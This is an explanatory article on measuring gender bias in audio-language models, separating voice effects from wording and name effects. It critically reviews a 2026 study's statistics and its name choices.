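# Gender bias in audio-language models: separating the effect of the voice from the effect of the words

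## What an audio-language model hears that a transcript leaves out

An audio-language model is a language model, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that processes speech directly instead of working from a transcript. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio, Google's Gemini models and the open model Qwen2-Audio. A voice usually gives listeners some idea of whether a man or a woman is speaking, which raises the question of whether these models give different answers to men and women who say exactly the same thing.

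A gender difference in an audio-language model's responses could come from the voice or from the words. Text-only language models also link men and women with different jobs and traits, and an audio-language model contains a text model. Most work in this field therefore tries to separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the words or a name.

### From sound to vectors

Earlier voice assistants used a cascade, in which speech recognition software transcribed the recording and the language model received only the text. *The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives Amazon Alexa, Apple's Siri and ChatGPT's early voice mode as examples. The transcript leaves out pitch, resonance, rhythm and loudness. If a man and a woman speak the same sentence and the software transcribes both correctly, the language model receives identical text, and any difference between its answers is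 due to chance. Transcription errors can still reveal something about the speaker, because speech recognition makes more mistakes with some groups than with others.

An audio-language model keeps the sound for longer. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a common design in which an audio encoder, a neural network trained to represent speech, converts the waveform into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). A smaller network, the adapter, converts these vectors into a form the language model can use. The words of the text prompt become vectors of the same size, so the language model can process sound and text together. It then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

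The amount of sound information that reaches the language model varies. According to *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026), Qwen2-Audio's encoder represents each padded recording as 1,500 vectors, averages neighbouring pairs and passes the resulting 750 to the language model. LLaMA-Omni2 joins its vectors in groups of five and passes 300. In the method described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a separate program instead assigns one of 4,096 codes to each fortieth of a second of sound, and the model processes the codes like words from an extra vocabulary. A minute of speech becomes 2,400 tokens.

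These designs can preserve information about the speaker's voice, but they don't guarantee it. Researchers check with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's internal vectors. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports that probes recovered the speaker's sex or gender from three speech encoders with F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.94, where guessing would score 0.5. One was from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, whose encoder design several audio-language models borrow. The information is more likely to be lost in the adapter. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) found that gender was much harder to recover after an adapter had mapped the speech into the vector space of a text translation model. The speech translation systems it studied are not audio-language models, but their adapters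 do much the same job.

A model can also retain information about the voice without using it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared audio-language models with cascades built around the same language model. When sorting spoken news items by topic, the model Ultravox and its matching cascade agreed almost perfectly (0.93 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). Pitch remained partly readable in Ultravox up to the last layer. Pitch and loudness should help a model recognise emotion, but erasing the directions in Ultravox's vectors that carried them lowered its accuracy on that task by only 3.1 percentage points. The same operation lowered Qwen2-Audio's accuracy by 18 points. Erasing random directions also damaged emotion recognition in both models, which makes this contrast less clear, and Billa did not test gender. The experiment still shows how a model might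 treat men's and women's voices alike because it works almost like a cascade, rather than because anyone has made it fair.

### Voice, wording and name

A recording of someone saying "I missed football practice because the bus was late" contains two kinds of cue about the speaker. The voice cue is whatever the sound conveys about them. The wording cue is the mention of football practice, which would lead many people to guess that the speaker is a boy or a man. A language model may have learned the same association from its training text. Transcription removes the voice cue but keeps the wording cue.

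A transcript contains a name cue only if someone adds a name. Researchers do this by changing the transcript to, say, "Emily says: I missed football practice because the bus was late", then running it again with Jake in place of Emily. In this named transcript, the name stands in for the voice, though imperfectly, since a first name can also suggest age, class or ethnicity. An unnamed transcript omits the name, and gives no indication of gender unless its wording suggests one, as the mention of football might here.

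The voice and the wording can suggest different genders, as when a woman reads the football sentence aloud. But a man reading it would say the same words, so the wording alone cannot create a difference in how the model responds to the two speakers. It can make an existing difference larger or smaller, which is one reason to prefer bland sentences.

### Gender gap, medium effect and amplification

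Suppose a researcher presents the sentence in each version and asks the model whether the speaker is more likely to be a lawyer or a legal assistant. The gender gap is the share of "lawyer" answers for men minus the share for women, with the words held constant. There is one gap in the voice condition, where the model receives recordings, and another in the text condition, where it receives named transcripts:

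gap in voice = share for men's voices − share for women's voices

gap in text = share for men's names − share for women's names

amplification = gap in voice − gap in text

The figures below are invented, and give the percentage of "lawyer" answers.

| Model | Text, man's name | Text, woman's name | Audio, man's voice | Audio, woman's voice | Gap in text | Gap in voice | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
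| A | 70 | 70 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Model A has no gender gap in text or audio, but its share of "lawyer" answers drops from 70 percent in text to 40 percent in audio for both women and men. A change that is the same for all speakers is a medium effect. Looking only at the results for women could wrongly suggest that the voice interface discriminates against them. Model B has a medium effect of 20 points and a gender bias that is equally large in both conditions. The voice makes the bias worse only in model C, and in model D it removes a bias that the names produced.

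Switching from text to speech can change a model's answers substantially, whoever is speaking. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to answer spoken questions in a style suited to either a child or an adult, depending on the speaker. Compared with a plain transcript, speech moved the answers towards the child's style by an average of 61 percentage points when the voice was a child's and 47 points when it was an adult's. Only the difference of about 14 points could reflect the speaker's age. The researchers suspect that training on speech favours a chatty style in general.

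They also divide the possible causes in a way that fits the definitions above. A "backbone effect" is a bias already present in the underlying text model, an "interaction effect" is the change from that baseline when the input is speech, and an "acoustic effect" arises when the encoder processes some speakers less reliably than others. Amplification measures the interaction effect, but a poor encoder can distort the measurement.

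Whether the gender gap is larger in audio than in text can also depend on the scale. A model might answer "lawyer" rather than "legal assistant" 60 percent of the time for men's names and 50 percent for women's, then 97 and 95 percent for their voices. In percentage points, the gap shrinks from 10 to 2. But the odds of "lawyer" (the number of "lawyer" answers for each "legal assistant" answer) are 1.5 times as high for men as for women in text and about 1.7 times as high in audio, so on this scale the gap grows. The logarithm of this ratio is called the log odds ratio, and it is zero when answers show no association with gender. Both scales are valid, so a researcher who picks one after seeing the results can get either conclusion.

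### What "gender" means in these studies

In studies of these models, gender nearly always means one of two labels, female or male. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, used 970 recordings of people who identified themselves as female or male, together with 400 synthetic clips. He and colleagues tested for gender bias using only synthetic speech, with 20 male and 23 female voices from Google's text-to-speech service. Because a synthetic voice has no gender of its own, its label records either the gender its maker intended or the gender listeners hear.

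A speaker's self-reported gender can differ from the gender others perceive in their voice. A woman with a low voice counts as a woman in self-reported data even if most listeners, and the model, would classify her voice as male. If the model then responds to her as it does to men, the measured gender gap shrinks, although she may be affected by the stereotypes under study. This mismatch rarely arises with synthetic voices, because their makers tend to choose ones that sound clearly male or female. That makes the experiment cleaner but less representative. Ambilduke and colleagues, whose stereotype tests also use synthetic voices, caution that such voices may lack the variety of human speech. They call their two gender categories an experimental abstraction and say that their results concern the use of cues in speech, which may reflect perceived rather than self-identified gender.

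These comparisons leave out non-binary speakers and give no separate results for transgender speakers, whose voices may or may not match what listeners expect. A finding that a model treats "women" differently therefore means only that it responds differently, on average, to recordings with that label. Text comparisons have a similar problem, since they treat a first name as male or female based only on who usually has it.

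### Two older experiments

The voice comparison comes from the matched-guise experiment in sociolinguistics, which Lambert, Hodgson, Gardner and Fillenbaum introduced in 1960 to study attitudes to English and French in Canada. In their procedure, which Soukup quotes in *On matching speaker (dis)guises*, four bilingual men each recorded a passage of French philosophical prose, about two and a half minutes long, and an English translation of it. Listeners heard these eight recordings and two from filler voices, and were meant to believe that ten different men had made them. If they rated the same man differently in his two guises, the language had to be the reason, because the speaker and content had stayed the same. A gender test has to keep the words the same and change the speaker instead. This makes it closer to a later variant, the verbal guise, in which different people record the different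 versions, and it gives up some control, since two people differ in more than gender. A model is easier to test than a person in one respect, because it can't recognise a voice from an earlier recording if each recording goes into a fresh conversation. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, had already adapted the method to text models, with written dialects as the guises.

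The named transcript comes from another tradition, in which researchers change the name on a document and nothing else. In *Are Women Prejudiced Against Women?* (1968), the psychologist Philip Goldberg gave 40 college women six professional articles. Each article had a man's name as author in half the booklets and a woman's in the other half, such as John T. McKay and Joan T. McKay. Of 54 comparisons between average ratings, 44 favoured the male name, seven favoured the female name, and three were ties. The result became famous but did not hold up well. *Joan McKay Versus John McKay* (1989), a meta-analysis of studies with Goldberg's design, found a negligible average difference between ratings of men and women. The method lasted, and researchers also applied it to the job market, where British researchers were already using it to study discrimination against minorities by around 1970. The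 best-known version is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), for which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with White-sounding names needed about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with African-American-sounding names needed about 15.

Bertrand and Mullainathan used résumés rather than actors because earlier audits, which sent pairs of actors to job interviews, had been criticized on the grounds that no amount of training makes two actors identical in everything but race. Two résumés can be identical except for the name. Tests of audio-language models compare versions of both designs. Changing only the name in a transcript gives the same control as changing it on a résumé, but a pair of recordings, like a pair of actors, can differ in other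 ways, including accent, pace and microphone. Researchers can match the recordings closely, and they need to do so to test whether the voice alone changes the model's answers and whether it changes them more than text does.

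## The main experiment: the same speech as a recording and as a named transcript

In a March 2026 paper, Holtermann and colleagues gave audio-language models recordings of men and women saying the same words, and asked which of two terms, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant", better described the speaker. Then they asked the same questions about named transcripts. Three of the four models they compared this way gave more stereotyped answers to the voices than to the transcripts. GPT-4o Audio did the opposite for professions. Some of the smaller differences are less certain than the published statistics suggest.

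### The recordings

The 1,370 clips average about 12 seconds and come from three existing collections. A Google corpus of British and Irish accents supplied 500 of them. For that corpus, 120 volunteers recorded more than 31 hours of speech in six accents, and every volunteer's script included the same 50 lines (Demirşahin, Kjartansson and colleagues, 2020, *Open-source Multi-speaker Corpora of the English Accents in the British Isles*). Holtermann and colleagues left out the Irish accent, which lacked recordings from both genders. From each of the other five, they took 50 clips of women and 50 of men, with the same content for both genders.

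Another 470 clips come from Weinberger's *Speech Accent Archive* (2015), in which every speaker reads the same four-sentence paragraph about a shopping errand. The researchers kept only native English speakers and paired each man with a woman within five years of his age. The remaining 400 clips are synthetic and come from Spoken StereoSet, a dataset from an earlier test of bias in speech models. Each text has a male and a female version.

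The clips are matched more strictly for words than for anything else. According to their project page, Holtermann and colleagues also matched them for accent, duration and age range, but the paper describes age matching only for the archive. The archive's contributors also don't all use the same recording equipment. With 235 men and 235 women, such differences should mostly cancel out unless they are related to gender. They are less likely to cancel out in the 500 British clips, which come from fewer than 120 people. Each person recorded more than four clips on average, so one unusual voice counts several times.

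The texts repeat even more than the speakers do. All 470 archive clips share one transcript. The British clips probably contain no more than 50 different texts, since each of the ten groups (five accents, two genders) has 50 clips and the content is the same across groups. The synthetic clips contain at most 200, because each text occurs in at least two of them. The whole dataset therefore has at most about 250 different texts.

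### The questions and the text version

The researchers chose the professions using figures on the American workforce in 2020. From each of 12 broad occupational categories, they took the jobs with the highest and lowest shares of women, which gave pairs such as legal assistant and lawyer, dental hygienist and emergency medical technician, and childcare worker and barber. The 12 adjective pairs include emotional and logical, warm and cold, and weak and strong. "Collaborative" and "independent" each occur in two pairs.

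Some of the profession pairs, such as lawyer and legal assistant or head cook and server, differ in status as well as in gender. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model that treats women's voices as less senior from one that links women with particular jobs, because both would choose the same answers. It can still show that the speaker's gender changed the answer. A paragraph about buying peas and cheese doesn't indicate whether the speaker is a lawyer, so a model without gender bias should choose "lawyer" equally often for men and women.

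Each question had three wordings with the same meaning, all of which referred to "the speaker" so that the prompt gave no hint of gender. With 1,370 clips, 12 term pairs and three wordings, each model gave 49,320 answers about professions and another 49,320 about adjectives.

For the text condition, the researchers replaced each recording with a line of the form "[name] says: [speech text]" and kept the questions the same. The names were the 50 most common for each gender in American data on births between 1925 and 2024. GPT-4o Audio does not accept a request without an audio file, so the researchers attached a silent one. The other models received only text.

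The archive paragraph slightly complicates this comparison because it mentions two people, Stella and her brother Bob. In about a third of the named transcripts, the speaker's name appears alongside these unrelated female and male names. The recordings mention Stella and Bob too, but the voice clearly belongs to the person speaking. This could make the name a weaker cue than the voice for reasons specific to this paragraph.

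### The log odds ratio

Holtermann and colleagues measure bias with the log odds ratio. They call one term in each pair male-coded ("lawyer") and the other female-coded ("legal assistant"), then count four kinds of answer:

- A: male speaker, male-coded term
- B: male speaker, female-coded term
- C: female speaker, male-coded term
- D: female speaker, female-coded term

log odds ratio = ln [(A × D) / (B × C)]

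A and D are the stereotyped answers, and B and C are the counter-stereotyped ones, so a positive result indicates stereotyping. The fraction is the odds of a male-coded answer for men (A/B) divided by the same odds for women (C/D).

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the log odds ratio for professions was 0.629 with voices. To see what this means, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about men and 1,000 about women, and treats the genders symmetrically. It chooses the male-coded job 578 times for men and 422 times for women:

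ln [(578 × 578) / (422 × 422)] = ln 1.876 = 0.629

With the recording, about 58 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices match the stereotype, a gender gap of 57.8 − 42.2 = 15.6 percentage points. Its log odds ratio in text was 0.233. On the same assumption, about 53 percent of its text choices match the stereotype, and the gap is about 6 points. The amplification, which is the difference between the two gaps, is roughly 10 points.

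Unlike the percentages, the log odds ratio doesn't depend on the assumption of symmetry. A model that chose the male-coded job for 40 percent of men and 26.2 percent of women would also score about 0.63, although it prefers female-coded jobs overall. This makes the measure suitable for comparing audio with text. If switching to audio multiplies the odds of "lawyer" by the same factor for men and women, the log odds ratio stays the same, so that shift can't be mistaken for amplification.

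However, adding up the answers from all 12 pairs before calculating the ratio brings back a problem, because the combined odds ratio can be smaller than the ratio within each pair. Imagine a model whose odds of choosing the male-coded job are twice as high for men as for women in each of two pairs. In the first pair, it chooses the male-coded job for 90 percent of men and 82 percent of women. In the second, it does so for 18 percent of men and 10 percent of women. Across both pairs, it chooses male-coded jobs for 54 percent of men and 46 percent of women, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.4 instead of 2.

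Strong preferences for particular terms can therefore hide part of the effect of gender. If a model's preferences were stronger when it read a transcript than when it heard a recording, the combined log odds ratio would be lower for text, even if gender had the same influence within every pair. Calculating the ratio for each pair and then averaging would avoid this. Holtermann and colleagues combine the counts first, so their results could be somewhat distorted in either direction.

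### Voice and text results

The researchers tested eight models available in November 2025. When given recordings, five showed a stereotyped association on both professions and adjectives that was unlikely to be due to chance: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2-Audio, GPT-4o Audio and MERaLiON-1, a model developed for Singapore. The other three were MERaLiON-2, Voxtral and LLaMA-Omni2.

The comparison between voice and text includes only four models. The table below gives their log odds ratios with 95 percent confidence intervals, the ranges of values compatible with the data under the statistical assumptions. The last column converts the ratios into approximate percentages of stereotyped choices, again assuming symmetry.

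| Task | Model | Voice | Text | Voice minus text | Stereotyped choices, voice and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.629 (0.593 to 0.666) | 0.233 (0.198 to 0.269) | 0.396 | 58% and 53% |
| Professions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.371 (0.335 to 0.406) | 0.154 (0.117 to 0.192) | 0.217 | 55% and 52% |
| Professions | Qwen2-Audio | 0.315 (0.278 to 0.353) | 0.062 (0.024 to 0.099) | 0.253 | 54% and 51% |
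| Professions | GPT-4o Audio | 0.090 (0.054 to 0.125) | 0.399 (0.362 to 0.436) | −0.309 | 51% and 55% |
| Adjectives | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.341 (0.305 to 0.376) | 0.085 (0.050 to 0.120) | 0.256 | 54% and 51% |
| Adjectives | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.159 (0.120 to 0.197) | 0.082 (0.047 to 0.118) | 0.077 | 52% and 51% |
| Adjectives | Qwen2-Audio | 0.214 (0.176 to 0.253) | 0.138 (0.104 to 0.173) | 0.076 | 53% and 52% |
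| Adjectives | GPT-4o Audio | 0.054 (0.020 to 0.087) | 0.028 (−0.005 to 0.061) | 0.026 | 51% and 50% |

Both Gemini models and Qwen2-Audio were more biased with voices than with names on both tasks. GPT-4o Audio was much more biased with names than with voices on professions, and its text result of 0.399 is the second highest number in the table, after Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.629. On adjectives, its two results did not differ significantly. The silent file is one possible reason for the reversal on professions. Another is that GPT-4o Audio has a safeguard against inferring gender from a voice, which a written name might not trigger.

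Holtermann and colleagues write on their project page that existing methods of reducing bias fail "catastrophically" when a model takes voice input, but that word is too strong for the results in the table. The model with the largest increase makes about five more stereotypical choices in every hundred, and GPT-4o Audio makes about four fewer on professions. A small shift can still matter in a system with many users, but the models had to choose between two terms, so the results don't show how often a stereotype would affect an ordinary conversation.

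### The average increase

According to the paper and the project page, voice raised the log odds ratio by an average of 0.14 for adjectives and 0.11 for professions. The table instead gives a mean difference of 0.109 for adjectives and 0.139 for professions, so the authors seem to have swapped the labels.

The average for professions also combines substantial increases in three models with a large decrease in GPT-4o Audio. Without GPT-4o Audio, the means are 0.29 for professions and 0.14 for adjectives, but leaving out the one model with the opposite result would exaggerate the case for amplification. The separate results are more informative than the overall average, which describes none of the four models well.

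The choice of models affects the average as well. On professions, the four in the comparison are the ones with the largest voice bias of the eight. The voice results for the rest were much smaller:

| Model | Professions, voice | Adjectives, voice |
|---|---|---|
| MERaLiON-1 | 0.079 (0.043 to 0.114) | 0.080 (0.042 to 0.117) |
| MERaLiON-2 | 0.037 (−0.004 to 0.077) | 0.007 (−0.031 to 0.044) |
| Voxtral | 0.029 (−0.007 to 0.065) | −0.040 (−0.075 to −0.005) |
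| LLaMA-Omni2 | 0.017 (−0.018 to 0.052) | −0.010 (−0.047 to 0.028) |

A model with a strong voice bias is more likely to have a voice bias that exceeds its text bias. Voxtral's result for professions is only 0.029, so voice can't amplify its bias by much, and if Voxtral associates names with stereotyped jobs even slightly, its voice bias is smaller than its text bias. If all four of these models had a log odds ratio of zero in text, the average increase across the eight models would be about 0.09 for professions and 0.06 for adjectives. Any stereotyped bias in text would make the average lower, and only counter-stereotyped answers in text could make it higher. The experiment shows that voice amplifies bias in some models, but it can't give a typical figure for audio-language models.

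### How the paired permutation test works

Holtermann and colleagues used a paired permutation test to check whether a difference between voice and text could be due to chance. Each voice answer is paired with a text answer that has the same words, term pair and question wording, so a test for two separate samples would not fit.

The test assumes that the medium makes no difference. If so, the labels "voice" and "text" can be swapped within any pair of answers. For each pair, a computer swaps the labels with a probability of one half. It then recalculates both log odds ratios and records the difference between them. It repeats this procedure 100,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled datasets in which the difference is at least as large as in the real data.

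For Gemini 2.5 Flash on adjectives, the real difference was 0.077, and only about 13 of the 100,000 shuffles produced a difference that large (p = 0.00013). The count was about 29 for Qwen2-Audio and about 5,500 for GPT-4o Audio, whose p-value of 0.055 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers then applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which accounts for the higher chance of a false positive when testing several models. With four models, it multiplies the smallest p-value by four, the next smallest by three, and so on. This raises Gemini 2.5 Flash's p-value to 0.00039 and Qwen2-Audio's to 0.00058.

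The paper's table gives a corrected p-value of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ for Qwen2-Audio on professions, which is too small to come from a test with 100,000 shuffles. The usual formula adds one to both the number of shuffles that match the real difference and the total number of shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/100,001, or about 10⁻⁵. Correcting for four models raises that minimum to about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The entry must come from a different calculation or a mistake. The difference of 0.253 is large enough that the conclusion for Qwen2-Audio doesn't depend on this p-value, but the p-value isn't evidence of extraordinary certainty.

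The paper's p-values for the voice results alone have a similar flaw. Several are about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, which is a product of rounding because standard computer arithmetic can't store a smaller positive number.

### Why 49,320 answers are not 49,320 separate observations

The more serious problem is that the answers are not independent. A model gives 36 answers about professions for each clip, one for each combination of term pair and wording. If something about a woman's voice leads the model to choose "secretary", it may also lead the model to choose "cashier" and "event planner", so 36 answers about her contain less information than one answer about each of 36 women.

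The published intervals do not allow for this. If 49,320 independent answers were spread evenly over the four cells of the formula, the 95 percent interval for the log odds ratio would extend about 0.035 on either side of the estimate. The paper's intervals extend between 0.033 and 0.040, as one would expect if the researchers had counted every answer as a separate observation. The permutation test relies on the same assumption, because each swap is decided independently.

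How much this matters depends on how similar the answers within a group are. For groups of equal size, intervals need to be wider by a factor of

√(1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of answers in each group and r is the correlation between them. With 36 answers per clip, a correlation of only 0.1 gives a factor of 2.1. That would be enough to raise the p-values for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2-Audio on adjectives above 0.05, even before the correction for multiple tests. The published results don't include the actual correlation, so it isn't clear whether these two differences are real.

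Gemini 2.5 Pro's increase on professions is much more robust. In the most extreme case, where all 36 answers about a clip are copies of one another, the intervals would have to be six times as wide. The difference would then be 0.396 ± about 0.31, and the interval would still exclude zero. This calculation accounts only for repetition within a clip, but real answers are unlikely to be close to perfect copies.

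Clips also share speakers and texts. The text condition is especially repetitive because the 470 archive clips all have the same transcript, and 50 male and 50 female names allow at most 100 named versions of it. The paper gives two accounts of how the models generated their answers, one with no randomness for most models and one with very little. On either account, a model will nearly always give the same answer to an identical prompt, so the repeats add almost no information. Yet the text intervals are about as narrow as the voice intervals.

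Some kinds of sharing don't make the results less certain. If a model tends to choose "barber" over "childcare worker" for everyone, that preference affects men and women equally and largely cancels out in the comparison. Effects specific to one speaker don't cancel out, because each speaker belongs to only one gender group. The results may also depend on which 12 term pairs were used. If a model shows a large gender gap for lawyers and legal assistants but none for couriers and secretaries, 12 other pairs could give quite different results, and adding more clips would not help with that.

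### Shuffling whole speakers

A better test keeps all the answers about one speaker together. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) used this approach in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* to study whether speech models serve some groups of speakers less well than others. They generated 120 sentences in ten speaking styles and 24 synthetic voices, which varied in gender, age and accent. They tested two commercial models, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live, on four of the styles, with 11,520 trials per model.

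They then asked whether a difference in accuracy between groups of speakers was larger than chance would produce. Each voice occurs in 480 trials. Shuffling the trials one by one would have treated these as 480 different speakers, so the researchers reassigned whole voices to groups and moved all 480 trials at once. They did this 10,000 times and calculated

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one) / (10,000 + 1)

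The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.0001. To check the method, Shamsaie and Modarressi simulated data in which answers for the same speaker were related but no real gap existed. At a threshold of 0.05, a sound test should find a gap in 5 percent of such cases, and theirs found one in 5.8 percent. It also detected a simulated gap of nine percentage points. One of the real gaps it confirmed was in recognising speaking style, where gpt-realtime-2 was right for 71.4 percent of clips with female voices and 65.2 percent with male voices. This is a difference in performance rather than stereotyping, but the statistical problem is the same.

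The same idea would work for comparing voice with text. The computer would decide once per speaker whether to swap the "voice" and "text" labels, and apply that decision to all of the speaker's answers. For the gender gap in voice alone, it would shuffle the "male" and "female" labels among speakers, keeping each speaker's answers together, ideally within the same accent or between the two members of a matched pair.

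Shuffling speakers does not deal with the repeated texts. Shamsaie and Modarressi handle those separately with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing texts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result each time. The spread of the results indicates how much the finding depends on which texts were used. In Holtermann and colleagues' dataset, where one paragraph makes up a third of the clips, the spread could be considerable. Reporting the archive clips separately would also help show whether the other two collections give the same answer.

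Running these tests on the original data requires the individual answers, with the speaker, text and name for each one. Holtermann and colleagues promise to release their analysis code when the paper is formally published. Their project page mentions no code so far and cites only the March 2026 preprint. The recordings are public, so other researchers could repeat the experiment, but they would have to select their own clips and assign the names again.

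### Comparing two speakers directly

In another part of the study, each model heard a man and a woman saying the same thing and had to choose between them. Most of the models accept only one audio file, so the researchers joined the two clips with a two-second pause and called the speakers A and B. They ran every pair in both orders, because otherwise a model that always picked the first speaker for a particular role could appear to have a gender bias.

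The model first wrote a short profile of each speaker and then gave each a role in an invented situation. In the first, two colleagues start a project, and the model decides who should be the leader and who should be the supporter. In the second, two family members take online courses, one in a subject such as physics and the other in a subject such as the humanities. In the third, a young married couple run two workshops, one on a topic such as home and the other on a topic such as professional life.

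Holtermann and colleagues score the choices by adding the share of women who receive a stereotypically female role to the share of men who receive a stereotypically male one, then subtracting 1. A score of 1 means every choice matches the stereotype, 0 means no overall bias, and −1 means every choice goes against it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.54 in the married-couple scenario, so about 77 percent of its choices were stereotyped. Every score was significantly above zero except Qwen2-Audio's in the same scenario.

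These biases are much larger than those for single speakers, where even Gemini 2.5 Pro made stereotyped choices only about 58 percent of the time. Several differences between the tasks could explain this. When two speakers say the same words, a model has little except their voices to base its decision on. Describing the speakers as a married couple may also bring ideas about husbands and wives into a question about home and work. And because the model writes the profiles first, any stereotype in them can carry over into its choice of roles.

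The result shows that these models can use the difference between two voices when a task pushes them to distinguish between speakers. It doesn't show whether voice amplifies the bias, because the researchers report no text version of this task. The models might have assigned the roles just as stereotypically if given two transcripts of the same sentence, one introduced by "Emily says" and the other by "Jake says".

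## Choosing the names attached to the transcript

The result of a voice-text comparison depends on the names as much as on the recordings. Subtracting the gap in text from the gap in voice relies on two assumptions that can easily fail: that "Emily says" gives a model about as much information about gender as a woman's voice does, and that gender is the only difference between the names Emily and Jake that affects the answer.

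### What a name conveys

A recording suggests a speaker's age and, through the accent, where the speaker comes from. A first name also suggests age and origin, but it may not match the voice. For example, "Dorothy says" suggests an elderly woman even if the recorded speaker is a student. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that names convey education, income and citizenship as well as ethnicity and class.

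A name is also an explicit label. Emily is spelled the same way every time, and a model's training text will have often paired it with "she" and "her". From a voice, the model has to infer the speaker's gender using pitch, resonance and other features, some of which overlap between men and women. A model that does this badly may still easily recognise Emily as a woman's name.

Some names indicate gender less clearly than Emily does. In *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), the labels from the language models Haiku and Gemini matched the majority gender for 94.4 and 95.7 percent of the unambiguous names they labelled. For the most ambiguous names, every tool in the comparison would have been right about 51 or 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Clarity also varies with a name's origin. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that two commercial tools that infer gender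 from names disagreed on 13.16 percent of Persian names and 3.48 percent of English ones.

Even an invented name can suggest a gender. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2023) tested early 2023 versions of ChatGPT, now of historical interest, by having the model complete fragments such as "Although Pelcra was sick". It used feminine pronouns for 71 percent of names ending in a vowel, like Pelcra, and 25 percent of names ending in a consonant, like Pelcrad.

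### The list used in the main experiment

Holtermann and colleagues took their names from the US Social Security Administration's *Top Names Over the Last 100 Years*. Because the list covers a century, it mixes names from different generations. The agency warns that these names were not popular in every year, and that Mary, the top female name, has ranked as low as 134th.

The female top 50 includes Betty, Dorothy and Shirley as well as Emma and Olivia. Dorothy was the seventh most common name for girls from 1900 to 1909, according to the Social Security Administration's *Top names of the 1900s*. Frank, George and Edward, all in the male top 50, were among the ten most common boys' names in the same decade. Olivia and Emma were the two most common names for girls born in 2023 and 2024, according to the agency's *Top 5 Names in Each of the Last 100 Years*. If anything, the century list understates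 the older names, because many Americans born before 1937 never applied for a Social Security card and are therefore missing from the data, according to *Background information for popular names*.

This mixture can undo the age matching of the Speech Accent Archive clips, because the transcripts of a matched pair could carry the names Tyler and Dorothy. If the model then chose "courier" for Tyler and "secretary" for Dorothy, the reason might be the ages their names suggest. Such differences cancel out on average if the male and female names suggest the same range of ages, but the agency's method of compiling the list doesn't ensure that they do.

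The male names are also more common. The published counts add up to about 74 million births for the 50 male names and 42 million for the 50 female names, so the average male name is nearly 1.8 times as frequent. Pairing names by rank would not remove this difference. The second-ranked male name, Michael, has 4.35 million births, while the second-ranked female name, Patricia, has 1.54 million.

Ethnicity is less of a problem here. Maria may be the only name in either top 50 that many readers would take for Hispanic, since Jose and Juan rank 53rd and 87th. Because of this uniformity, however, the results in text apply mainly to names common among White Americans.

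The names on the list are American, but 500 of the clips are of British speakers. A transcript removes the accent, so an American name may make the speaker seem American. Many of the names, such as James and Elizabeth, are just as familiar in Britain, but others, such as Brandon and Debra, are less familiar there. Since the male and female names are equally American, the mismatch can't create a gender gap by itself, but it can change the size of the gap if a model stereotypes American and British women somewhat differently. Researchers who study nationality are more careful about this. For example, *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) uses separate sources for American and British names.

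The paper doesn't explain how the researchers matched names with clips. It says only that the names were "selected from" the top 50, so the researchers may not have used all of them, and readers can't check because the code is unreleased. If they used all 100 names equally often and gave each clip one name, each name would appear with about 14 clips and account for roughly 490 answers about professions. The matching method matters because if a name occurs mostly with one text or accent, its effect can't be separated from the effect of that text or accent. Random assignment would prevent such systematic links, but it would not remove differences in age or frequency between the male and female lists.

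### Evidence that other properties matter

A name's age and popularity affect how models respond to it. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) gave five small open models 30 sentences with a blank, such as one about someone going to a 20th high school reunion, and asked which of two names fitted better. The names came from the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s and the 2010s. Across 300,000 answers, the models generally preferred names that were female, older, more popular and more typical of White Americans.

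The researchers estimated the influence of each property on the log-odds scale, where zero means no influence. For Mistral 7B, gender had the largest estimate (0.79), followed by popularity (0.41) and age (0.34). For Phi-3.5 Mini, age (0.64) and popularity (0.58) had larger estimates than gender (0.44). Implied ethnicity had the smallest estimate in both models. These figures depend on how the researchers scaled each property, so the order is only a rough guide. The task is also the reverse of using a named transcript, because the model picks a name to suit a description. Still, the results show that a preference for popular names could be mistaken for a gender effect when one gender's names are more popular.

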